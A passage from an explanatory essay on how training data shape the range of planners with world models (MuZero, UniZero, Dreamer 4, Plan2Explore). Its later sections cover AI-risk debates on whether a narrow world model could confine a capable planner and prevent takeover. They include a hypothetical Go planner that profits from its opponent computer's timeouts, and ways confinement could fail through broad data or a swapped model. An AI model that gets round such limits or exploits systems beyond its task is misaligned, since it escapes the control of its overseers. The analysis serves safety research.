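The researchers also had the models draw poles longer than any in training. The model that received c only in its observations drew a pole only as long as the longest in its training data. The redesigned model added pixels to the top of that pole, so it had learned, at least roughly, what a larger c means. A model's range can therefore extend somewhat beyond its data if its design lets it apply a relation learned in training to a new value.

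The training loss also affects generalisation. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) tested MuZero on new levels of ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. The paper added losses that train the model on observations as well as on rewards and values. These losses barely improved play on new levels when the model had trained on only 10 levels, but improved it substantially with 100 or more. The gain therefore depended on both the choice of loss and the variety of the data.

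### One network for many games

If training data determine a model's range, training one network on many games should give it a wide range. *UniZero* (2024) tests this with a successor to MuZero that keeps the tree search and uses a transformer as its world model. One network trained jointly on eight Atari games had a mean score of 46% of the human level. Eight separate UniZero networks averaged 32%, and a MuZero network trained on all eight games averaged 22%.

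The largest gain over separate training was in Alien, where the score rose from 580 to 1,003. The paper suggests that training on similar games such as Ms. Pacman helped, since both games take place in mazes. Joint training didn't improve the Ms. Pacman score, which was 989 compared with 1,012 for separate training. The joint network was larger than the separate ones, so shared data may not fully explain the higher average.

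Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) later trained UniZero jointly on eight Atari games in *One Model for All Tasks*. It learned Pong and Hero steadily, but its scores in Seaquest and Chopper Command rose and then collapsed. At the same time, many of the transformer's units stopped responding to any input, and the values in its internal states grew out of control.

Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to conflicts between games. Suppose a network has two weights. Training on an easy game alone would change them by (10, 0), and training on a hard game alone would change them by (−1, 1). Training on both adds these changes and moves the weights in the direction (9, 1). This raises the hard game's loss, because the dot product of (9, 1) and (−1, 1) is negative: 9 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −8. The network therefore gets worse at the hard game even though it is training on that game's data.

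Telling the network which game it was playing did little to prevent this, but a mixture of experts worked better. Each layer of this design contains eight small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to one of them. A ninth expert processes every input. Games that use different experts interfere less, because their data change different weights. Pu and colleagues call the resulting system ScaleZero.

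| Benchmark | Separate UniZero networks | One UniZero network | One ScaleZero network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games, mean (human = 100%) | 38% | 31% | 39% |
| 26 Atari games, median | 21% | 16% | 16% |
| 18 control tasks, mean score | 787 | – | 770 |
| 18 control tasks, median score | 875 | – | 887 |

ScaleZero roughly matches the separate networks, which is a real achievement given how badly the older design performed, but it doesn't show much benefit from sharing. The separate networks did better on 11 of the 18 control tasks and tied on two. On one task, spinning an object with a finger, joint training lowered the score from 811 to 574.

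The Atari games, the control tasks and a set of four text adventures each had their own joint network, so "one model" means one per group of tasks. Within each network, every task had its own output layers, and each control task also had its own encoder. A new game would need at least new output layers and training for them. TD-MPC2's 80-task agent also needed fine-tuning for new tasks.

Pu and colleagues also tried DINOv2, a ready-made image encoder that had worked well for planning in DINO-WM, but it brought no consistent gain on Atari. They suspect that the natural images it was trained on differ too much from Atari graphics. If so, even very broad training data can fail to cover the domain a planner needs.

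### Learning from recorded Minecraft play

Labelled experience is hard to collect because someone has to record which action preceded each change. Ordinary video is plentiful but has no such labels. After their experiments on DreamerV3's training signals, Hafner and colleagues suggested that later versions might learn from unlabelled data. Dreamer 4 tests how much a model can learn from such data.

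Hafner and colleagues trained several world models on 2,541 hours of video of paid players playing Minecraft. The players' mouse movements and key presses were also recorded, and each model was given a different amount of this action data. When a recording came without actions, the model received a fixed placeholder instead, so it had to learn the range of things that might happen next. Recordings with actions taught it which action leads to which of those futures.

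The researchers then had each model predict 16 frames of unfamiliar recordings from the player's actions, and compared the predictions with the real video. On their scale, a model trained with no actions scores 0% and a model trained with all the actions scores 100%.

| Action data in training | Pixel accuracy | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
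| Overworld only, tested in the Nether and End | 76% | 80% |

With actions for about 4% of the video, the model's predictions were nearly as good as with actions for all of it. The last row is more surprising, because the model predicted the effects of the player's actions fairly well in the Nether and the End, although all its action data came from the Overworld, where players begin. The Nether and the End are separate regions of the game with their own blocks and colours, and the training data included video of them, but without actions.

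This is good evidence that a model can combine what it learned from different data. The model learned what the Nether looks like from the video and what the keys do from the Overworld recordings. But the data had to include both. In an earlier test without any video of the Nether, the model generated poor results from scenes there. V-JEPA 2-AC also depends on learning different things from internet video and robot recordings.

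These tests measured the model's predictions rather than how well an agent played. The agent that looked for diamonds used the action data from the whole collection and records of events such as obtaining an item. It obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 episodes and a diamond in 0.7%, without practising in the real game.

The choice of recordings also affects how well an agent can practise inside the model. Suppose players survive half their fights with a certain monster, and a developer keeps only the recordings that end with a diamond. In nearly all of those, the player survived. A model trained on them would predict that the player usually survives, and an agent practising inside it would learn to start fights. Hafner and colleagues guarded against this optimism by splitting the training sequences in half. They drew one half evenly from all the recordings, and the world model learned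 to predict only from that half. They chose the sequences in the other half because each contained a completed task, and used them to teach the policy what to imitate.

### Data that the planner collects

Dreamer 4's world model depends on human players having visited the places it needs to cover. Most of the other agents collect their own data, which creates a feedback loop. UniZero, like MuZero, trains its world model on games played using its own tree search, so improving the search also changes the model.

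The effect can be large. Suppose a passage takes ten correct moves in a row, with four possible moves at each step, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start. An agent that moves at random gets through about once in a million attempts. A planner that picks the right move 90% of the time gets through on about 35% of attempts. Only the planner will record enough of the rooms beyond the passage to learn a model of them. Someone who later compared the two agents might credit the planner's success to its broader model, although the better choice of moves came first.

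The loop can also keep a model narrow. The robot that undervalued the ferry kept taking the bridge, so it never recorded the ferry crossing that would have corrected its model.

Planned exploration changes what the search is looking for. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that first explores without any task:

1. A world model learns from the data collected so far. Next to it, an ensemble of small networks learns to predict one step ahead.
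2. An exploration policy practises on imagined trajectories. Its reward is the disagreement between the ensemble's predictions.
3. The agent follows this policy in the real environment, adds the new data to the collection, and repeats the process.

Suppose five networks predict how far an object will slide. After many similar pushes, they predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, with a variance of 0.004. For an unfamiliar object they predict 0, 4, 1, 5 and 2, with a variance of 3.44, so the policy learns to push that object. Disagreement is a better guide than prediction error, which never goes away for random events. For a coin toss coded as 0 or 1, every network learns to predict 0.5. Each prediction is wrong by 0.5, but the networks agree, so the policy doesn't learn to keep tossing coins.

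When someone later specifies a task as a reward function, the agent trains a new policy inside the finished model, with little or no further data from the environment. The same model can serve several tasks because the exploration was not aimed at any one of them. The planner's earlier search widened the model, so its later reach depends partly on how it searched.

### When the data stay the same

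Dreamer 4 provides an unusually direct test of how much training data affects an agent's performance, because several agents learned from the same recordings of human players. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a model that had already learned from a far larger collection of images and text, obtained an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes, compared with Dreamer 4's 29%. An older agent, VPT, had imitated 270,000 hours of web video, about a hundred times as much as the shared recordings, using action labels that another network had predicted. It rarely got further than making sticks. A newer imitation agent did better than VPT using only the human players' recordings and their real actions.

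One of these comparisons also holds the world model fixed. Dreamer 4's policy first learns to imitate the recordings, using the world model's internal states. It then practises on imagined trajectories, while Hafner and colleagues freeze the world model and update only the policy and the value function. This practice made the agent reach each item more often and more quickly, with the largest improvements on the hardest items. The recordings and the model were already good enough for better play, but the agent needed further training to use them.

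People also supplied the objective. Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks from the recorded events and wrote the order in which the agent should attempt them to obtain a diamond. More video would improve the model's predictions, but it would not produce that order. Hamrick and colleagues found with their new Minipacman mazes that a better model also does not fix a value function that has learned from narrower data.

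## Whether a narrow model would keep a capable planner narrow

People in debates on AI risk draw opposite conclusions from the separation between a planner and its world model. If a planner builds every plan from its model's predictions, developers might be able to confine it by limiting what it models. But if the planning procedure is already general, a broader model might extend its reach with little further work. Both conclusions can be true, because a narrow model could confine a trained system as it stands even if developers could later broaden that model.

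### Red cars and blue cars

In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on Alignment Difficulty* (2021), the transcript of a conversation between two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo suggests that an AI could become far better than humans at proving theorems without having any goals about the outside world. He expects an AI to lack abilities that its training never rewarded. For instance, an agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours might lose track of what it was doing after a week. One reader proposed hiding so many details of the physical world and human biology from an AI that it couldn't model the world well enough to take over.

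Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that abilities overlap more than people expect. Training a system to drive red cars also makes it nearly able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks are almost the same. He thinks proving theorems, doing science and manipulating people also overlap, though less obviously. He also doubts that limits set by training will hold, and cites a language model that was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (pieces of text) and then worked on stretches of about 4,000.

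Yudkowsky allows for exceptions, such as a system that might prove a hard theorem by combining a deep search with many shallow patterns learned through self-play. He describes reasoning about cause and effect in a single preprogrammed domain as an intermediate case. But he knows of no task limited in this way that would protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs. The two men therefore disagree less about whether narrow planners are possible than about whether they would be useful enough.

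Experiments on transfer give the car argument mixed support. Prasanna and colleagues trained agents with a single pole length. The agents could then balance poles of unfamiliar lengths from numerical data but not from images, although the physics changed by the same amount in both cases. A system that learned to drive a red car from camera images could therefore fail with a blue one, unless its training included enough variety.

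An older dispute concerns how much work it takes to enter a new domain. Robin Hanson (2016), in *How Different AGI Software*, argues that most innovation comes from many small improvements made in practice, and that big jumps are rare. Yudkowsky answers such views in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) by pointing to AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that learned Go entirely from self-play. He argues that AlphaGo Zero should have been much more complicated if each domain required many purpose-built components from different companies. This is good evidence that a training procedure can be simple, but weak evidence about extending a trained planner, because the trained network could play only Go.

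### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler developed the case for limits at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. A translation service, for example, needs broad knowledge of languages but no long-term planning. Developers can limit what a service can do by limiting the information and computing power it receives, even if nobody understands how its network works internally. Services would also help develop new ones, so together they could do everything people want done without any single planner having that breadth.

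Drexler's argument doesn't depend only on narrow world models, since a short task and a small budget would also limit a planner with a broad model. These other limits matter more now than in 2019, because many AI services run on the same few language models, which learned from text about nearly everything. A request to such a model may still be a bounded task, but gaps in the model's knowledge do much less to limit it.

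### Wentworth's general-purpose search

The opposite case depends on where a planner's heuristics come from. If people have to write new heuristics by hand for each goal, a broader model won't extend a planner far. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that a planner can generate its own heuristics. He defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. People seem to have such a process. As an example, he describes someone whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation rules for a website and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

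People usually plan one part at a time instead of listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone who wants to buy groceries may notice that free time is scarce while shops are plentiful, so they first find a free hour and then pick a shop near wherever they will be. This can greatly reduce the search. A plan with six parts and ten options for each has a million complete versions, but a planner that can settle each part separately has only 60 options to check. Leon Lang objects in a comment that settling each part still involves trying out options. Wentworth answers that this is fine once the subproblem is small, and that most of the work is breaking up the large problem.

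Relaxation is one source of guidance, and FF performs it automatically by ignoring delete lists. Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, ignoring the walls in the small maze from the opening gives an estimated distance to any square, so the rule still works if the goal moves from G to the bottom right corner. The estimate from S is then five steps, which happens to be correct.

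Wentworth also expects training to produce such a search. If a solution needs few of a network's parameters, the others are free to vary, so many settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. In a varied environment, one general search takes fewer parameters than a separate rule for every problem. Even an agent with a single final goal has to solve many subproblems, such as getting to Sacramento on the way from Los Angeles to Seattle, and a search that accepts any goal can solve them. Thane Ruthenis adds in a comment that agents often meet situations whose solutions they can't have memorised, which puts direct pressure on them to be general.

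If Wentworth is right, a planner trained in one domain might already contain most of what it needs for others.

### Heuristics tied to one goal

A network trained for one goal may learn guidance that serves only that goal. Suppose it learns the true distance from every maze square to G. An agent that follows these distances reaches G by a shortest path. But if the goal moves to the bottom right corner while the agent is on the square just left of it, an agent following the same distances moves up, even though the new goal is one step to the right.

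Beren Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, explains why developers nevertheless build such systems. A planner with a fully separate model, search and reward is flexible, but running a full search at every step takes a lot of computing. Storing results in a policy or value function takes less, and the loss of flexibility hardly matters if the system has only one job. Training on reward alone can also narrow the world model, because the model drops information that doesn't affect that reward, and changing the goal later can't recover it.

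Millidge treats this as a trade-off between generality and resource use, and he expects its shape to influence whether we end up with a few general systems or many specialised ones. He derives the trade-off from the no-free-lunch theorem, which is a weak basis because the theorem averages over patternless problems that real planners never meet. But his argument doesn't need the theorem, because the computation that search requires and the space needed to store unused knowledge are enough to support it.

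In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) also bases his objection on the computation that search requires. A short program often solves a problem by searching, but a network has a fixed amount of computation, and any that it uses for search is unavailable for a better policy. Vendrov imagines a network limited to 50 consecutive steps of 100 million operations each. If judging one plan took 10 million operations, the network could judge only 500 plans and would have no computation left for proposing good ones. He expects training to favour a bundle of heuristics in most domains, but not in those with few exploitable regularities, such as randomised mazes.

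Part of this dispute is about words, since Vendrov reserves "search" for processes that evaluate many candidates. After reading Wentworth's post, Vendrov wrote in a comment that he was substantially more inclined to expect search inside networks because of heuristics generated by relaxation. He thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same layers repeatedly, and not to transformers. He still rejected the argument from compactness, asking why, if training favoured compact solutions, people could shrink a model like GPT-3 only about twofold before its performance dropped sharply. A later result weakens that objection. In 2023 Meta reported that its 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although LLaMA was trained differently and isn't a compressed copy of GPT-3.

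*Searching for Search* (2022) notes that researchers had very little idea which algorithms to expect neural networks to learn. The Sokoban network has since become one clear case, and it closely matches Vendrov's expectations because it is recurrent and learned to build plans on randomised levels. It applies the same path-extending weights to boxes and targets anywhere on the board, so its search can be retargeted in a limited way. But researchers changed only which route it took, and nobody has shown that it can accept a different kind of goal, such as keeping all the boxes away from the walls.

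Language models come closer to Wentworth's definition in their behaviour. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro planned nearly as well when random strings replaced every name. This is good evidence that broad training can produce broad planning ability. But we can't infer from it whether narrow training would produce the same ability and leave it unused, as the argument about extending a narrow planner requires.

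### LeCun's configurable world model

Yann LeCun's paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes designing one planner to be general, rather than relying on training to discover a general search. The proposed agent has a single world-model engine. A module called the configurator adjusts this engine, along with the perception and cost modules, to each task. An actor module then looks for actions that the world model predicts will have a low cost. LeCun argues that a single engine can share knowledge, such as how objects fall, between tasks, while separate models would each have to learn it.

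LeCun relies on a fixed part of the cost module, which learning cannot change, to shape the agent's behaviour. The design doesn't aim to confine the planner through its model. Configuring a broad model for Go would also differ from having only a Go model, because the system would keep the rest of its knowledge and could use it under another configuration.

As of 2026, researchers have built parts of the design but have not demonstrated the whole. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that pursues this approach. He also co-wrote the papers on DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel. DINO-WM needed a separately trained predictor for each environment. With V-JEPA 2-AC, people chose the intermediate pictures and the schedule, which is much of the work LeCun assigns to the configurator. These systems support the idea of a reusable optimiser, but it remains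 a hypothesis that one configurable model could serve most tasks.

### A Go planner that models only the board

The confinement claim is easiest to assess in a concrete case. Take a planner like AlphaZero whose model contains the rules of Go and nothing else. A state b is the current board with the recent positions, an action is a move, and g is the function that applies the rules. The planner scores a sequence of moves a_1, …, a_m by

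score = v(b_m), with b_k = g(b_(k−1), a_k)

where v is its value function. Now compare two situations with the same board, in one of which the opponent's computer is about to fail. Everything in the formula is identical, so each plan gets the same score in both situations, and the planner has no basis for treating them differently.

Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, all of them arrangements of stones on a board. A planner that models only these positions can't represent a plan to interfere with its opponent's computer, because neither the steps nor the result exist in its model. A faster or deeper search would find better moves but wouldn't add any new kind of state. In this case, the claim that a narrow model confines the planner follows from the definitions, so it holds however good the planner becomes.

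A narrow model limits what the planner can plan, but not every effect it has. Suppose two moves would each give an even chance of winning if both sides played on, but after the first move the opponent's program runs out of time in 10% of games. The first move then wins 55% of games (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). A value function trained on real results would learn to prefer that move, so the planner would benefit from a weakness in its opponent's computer without representing a computer. Training by self-play within the rules of Go prevents this, because neither side runs out of time.

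The guarantee therefore depends on the system's training as well as its model. It also assumes that the planner's only input is the board, that the planner stops learning, and that nobody gives it another model.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Suppose developers give the planner a camera that shows the board and the room, and retrain it. Whether its model then represents the opponent's computer depends partly on the training loss. MuZero's loss does not reward the model for encoding objects that don't affect the score, whereas DreamerV3's does reward it for reproducing the background. Experiments thus support the claim that richer observations lead to richer internal states, at least with some losses. Whether the planner would also make plans about the computer is conjecture. It can still only make moves in Go, so its data would contain few examples of an action that affects anything else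 in the room.

If the planner keeps learning from games against real opponents, anything that affects the results can influence its networks. Nayebi's theorem suggests that the planner does not need to know the hidden causes of what it observes. It could learn that a certain opponent weakens late in long games without having any concept of a processor or a memory limit.

The planner's own choices would also restrict what it learns, as MuZero's did, because a planner that only tries to win may collect little data outside familiar play. An agent that explores deliberately, like Plan2Explore, would probably widen its model faster. Both effects have experimental support in small environments. It is conjecture that a Go program would learn what a computer is in this way and then make plans about one.

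The confinement claim assumes a narrow model, so it doesn't apply to a model trained on broad data, even if the developers intend to use the system only for Go. Dreamer 4 could predict the effects of actions in regions of Minecraft for which it had no action data. A model that had learned from text and video about computers as well as Go might similarly predict things that its developers never meant it to plan about. If the system still did nothing but play Go, that would have to be because of its objective, its available actions or the rest of its training. Evidence about narrow models can't show how reliably those would restrict a very capable planner.

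A user could also keep the planner and replace its model. With a domain-independent planner such as FF, this takes only a new domain file, so a narrow model confines the planner only until someone replaces that file. The planning competitions have tested such replacements across dozens of domains.

AlphaZero's search code would run with the rules of chess, but its Go network couldn't judge a chess position. The old networks could still be used in the new mazes that Hamrick and colleagues tested, but even there a perfect model helped only somewhat. A better model alone may therefore do little for a planner that relies on learned guidance.

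Supplying the missing guidance doesn't have to take much human work, however. AlphaZero's developers obtained it for chess and shogi by running the same self-play procedure again, which took a lot of computing. This is the best evidence for the view that a capable planner is easy to extend, and it comes from games with exact, fast simulators. A robot in a home, or a program that runs a company, can't make millions of practice attempts. Extending a planner to such domains with little work would require broad data to supply the guidance, or a general-purpose search like the one Wentworth expects training to produce. The Sokoban and chess experiments found planning inside networks, but they didn't test whether that planning would work for a new kind of goal in a new domain.
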